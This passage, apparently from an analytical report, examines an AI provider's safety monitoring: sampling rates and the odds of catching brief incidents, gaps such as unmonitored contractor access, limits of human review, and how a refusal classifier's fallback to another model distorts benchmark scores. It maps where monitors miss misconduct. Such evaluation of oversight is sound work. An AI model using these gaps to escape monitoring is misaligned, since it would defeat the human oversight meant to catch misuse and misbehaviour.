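Other gaps are deliberate, because checking all traffic with a large model would take too much compute. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors check all internal traffic from some common agent tools, but only 0.02% of traffic in the least-monitored category. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

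If a monitor samples each step independently with a probability of 0.2%, the chance that it samples any part of a 10-step incident is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%. For a 500-step incident, the chance is 63%. Sampling is therefore reasonable for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it usually misses rare and brief events.

### What happened after an alarm

There is less evidence on responses, because companies tend to publish individual successes without reporting how many alarms there were. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The company said no AI developer had previously shared evidence of such misuse publicly (Zimmermann, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to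 develop biological weapons*, 2026). This single case shows that detection can lead to action, but not how often it does.

A fast response can still come too late, as happened with the contractors' API key. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks. A response time measured from the alarm leaves out those weeks.

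Human reviewers can also handle only a small number of cases. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from the internal monitors, so software has to filter out most of the alarms first. If the second filtering stage discards a true alarm, that alarm gets no response, so the monitor's recall alone would overstate how much misconduct the whole system catches.

Fable's fallback seems to have worked well for harmless questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, 17.6% of the tasks that moved to Opus succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those that stayed with Fable, although the two groups contain different tasks.

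These scores show how little legitimate users lose from the fallback, but they don't measure how well it protects against misuse. To measure that, a tester would have to compare how much useful help each model gives on harmful requests that trigger the classifier.

### Why outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5

The same fallback made Fable difficult to test. Most testers used Anthropic's programming interface, where refusal was the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to Opus automatically but recorded the switch only in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model had done the work. They also couldn't test Mythos 5, the model without Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

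The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a well-known set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

Testers who went ahead had to decide how to score refusals. Let f be the share of questions that Fable refuses, A its accuracy on the others, and B the fallback model's accuracy on the refused ones. The two usual scores are

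score with fallback = (1 − f)A + fB

score with refusals as failures = (1 − f)A

The two scores differ by fB, the share of questions Fable refused multiplied by Opus's accuracy on those questions. On GPQA Diamond the difference is 37.6 percentage points, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. If Opus was about 93% accurate on them, Fable refused about 40%. Neither score measures Fable's own accuracy on the whole test. With 40% of the questions refused, that accuracy could be anywhere from 56%, if Fable would have got all the refused questions wrong, to 96%, if it would have got them all right.

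The choice of score moved Fable from second place to 94th in Vals AI's ranking for that test. The same choice lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index of work tasks only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks triggered the classifiers. A general average can therefore barely change even when the model is nearly unusable in one subject.

A score that includes the fallback can also credit Fable with another model's work. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, ranked Fable first on its main index with a combined score, although the system fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks. On another benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a combined score there would be little evidence of Fable's own performance.

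Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus, close to 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well above 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. On all tasks, including those that Opus took over, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The first comparison is fair to the models because it scores them on the same tasks, but those tasks don't represent the whole test, since the classifiers removed many of the science questions.

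The published figures from this test are also slightly inconsistent. If Opus had taken over all of the roughly 35% of tasks that the testers reported Fable refused, the combined pass rate would be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. The figures probably cover slightly different sets of tasks, which readers could check if the testers published the raw counts.

The most useful score depends on the reader's purpose. For customers who use the fallback, it is the combined score, and for those who don't, it is the score that counts refusals as failures. Judging how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed requires a score measured without them, which only Anthropic or testers with special access can produce.

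Benchmark reports should therefore include both public scores, the share of tasks affected in each subject, and a comparison of all models on the unaffected tasks. They should also state which model answered each question and the test date. All the results above predate the August retraining, so Fable's refusal rate on GPQA Diamond has probably fallen since.

### Figures a provider should publish

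| Figure | Gap it would address |
|---|---|
| Miss rate on clearly harmful requests and on dual-use requests, before and after each retraining | Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks but no miss rate |
| False-positive rate for each subject | Fable's overall score on work tasks barely changed, while it refused about 40% of a science test |
| Share of traffic that each monitor checks, including traffic from staff and contractors, with a list of exemptions | The biological classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges |
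| Results of regular tests with known violations, and the time from each failure to its discovery | The contractor gap lasted eleven months |
| Recall of any model used to search old conversations | The review's reassuring result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed |
| Number of alarms, the share that led to each response, and the time each response took from the start of the problem | Anthropic acted within 90 minutes on access that had been open for weeks |
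| Share of answers written by a fallback model, with a label on each answer and the classifier's version | Testers had to search logs to find out whether Fable or Opus had answered |
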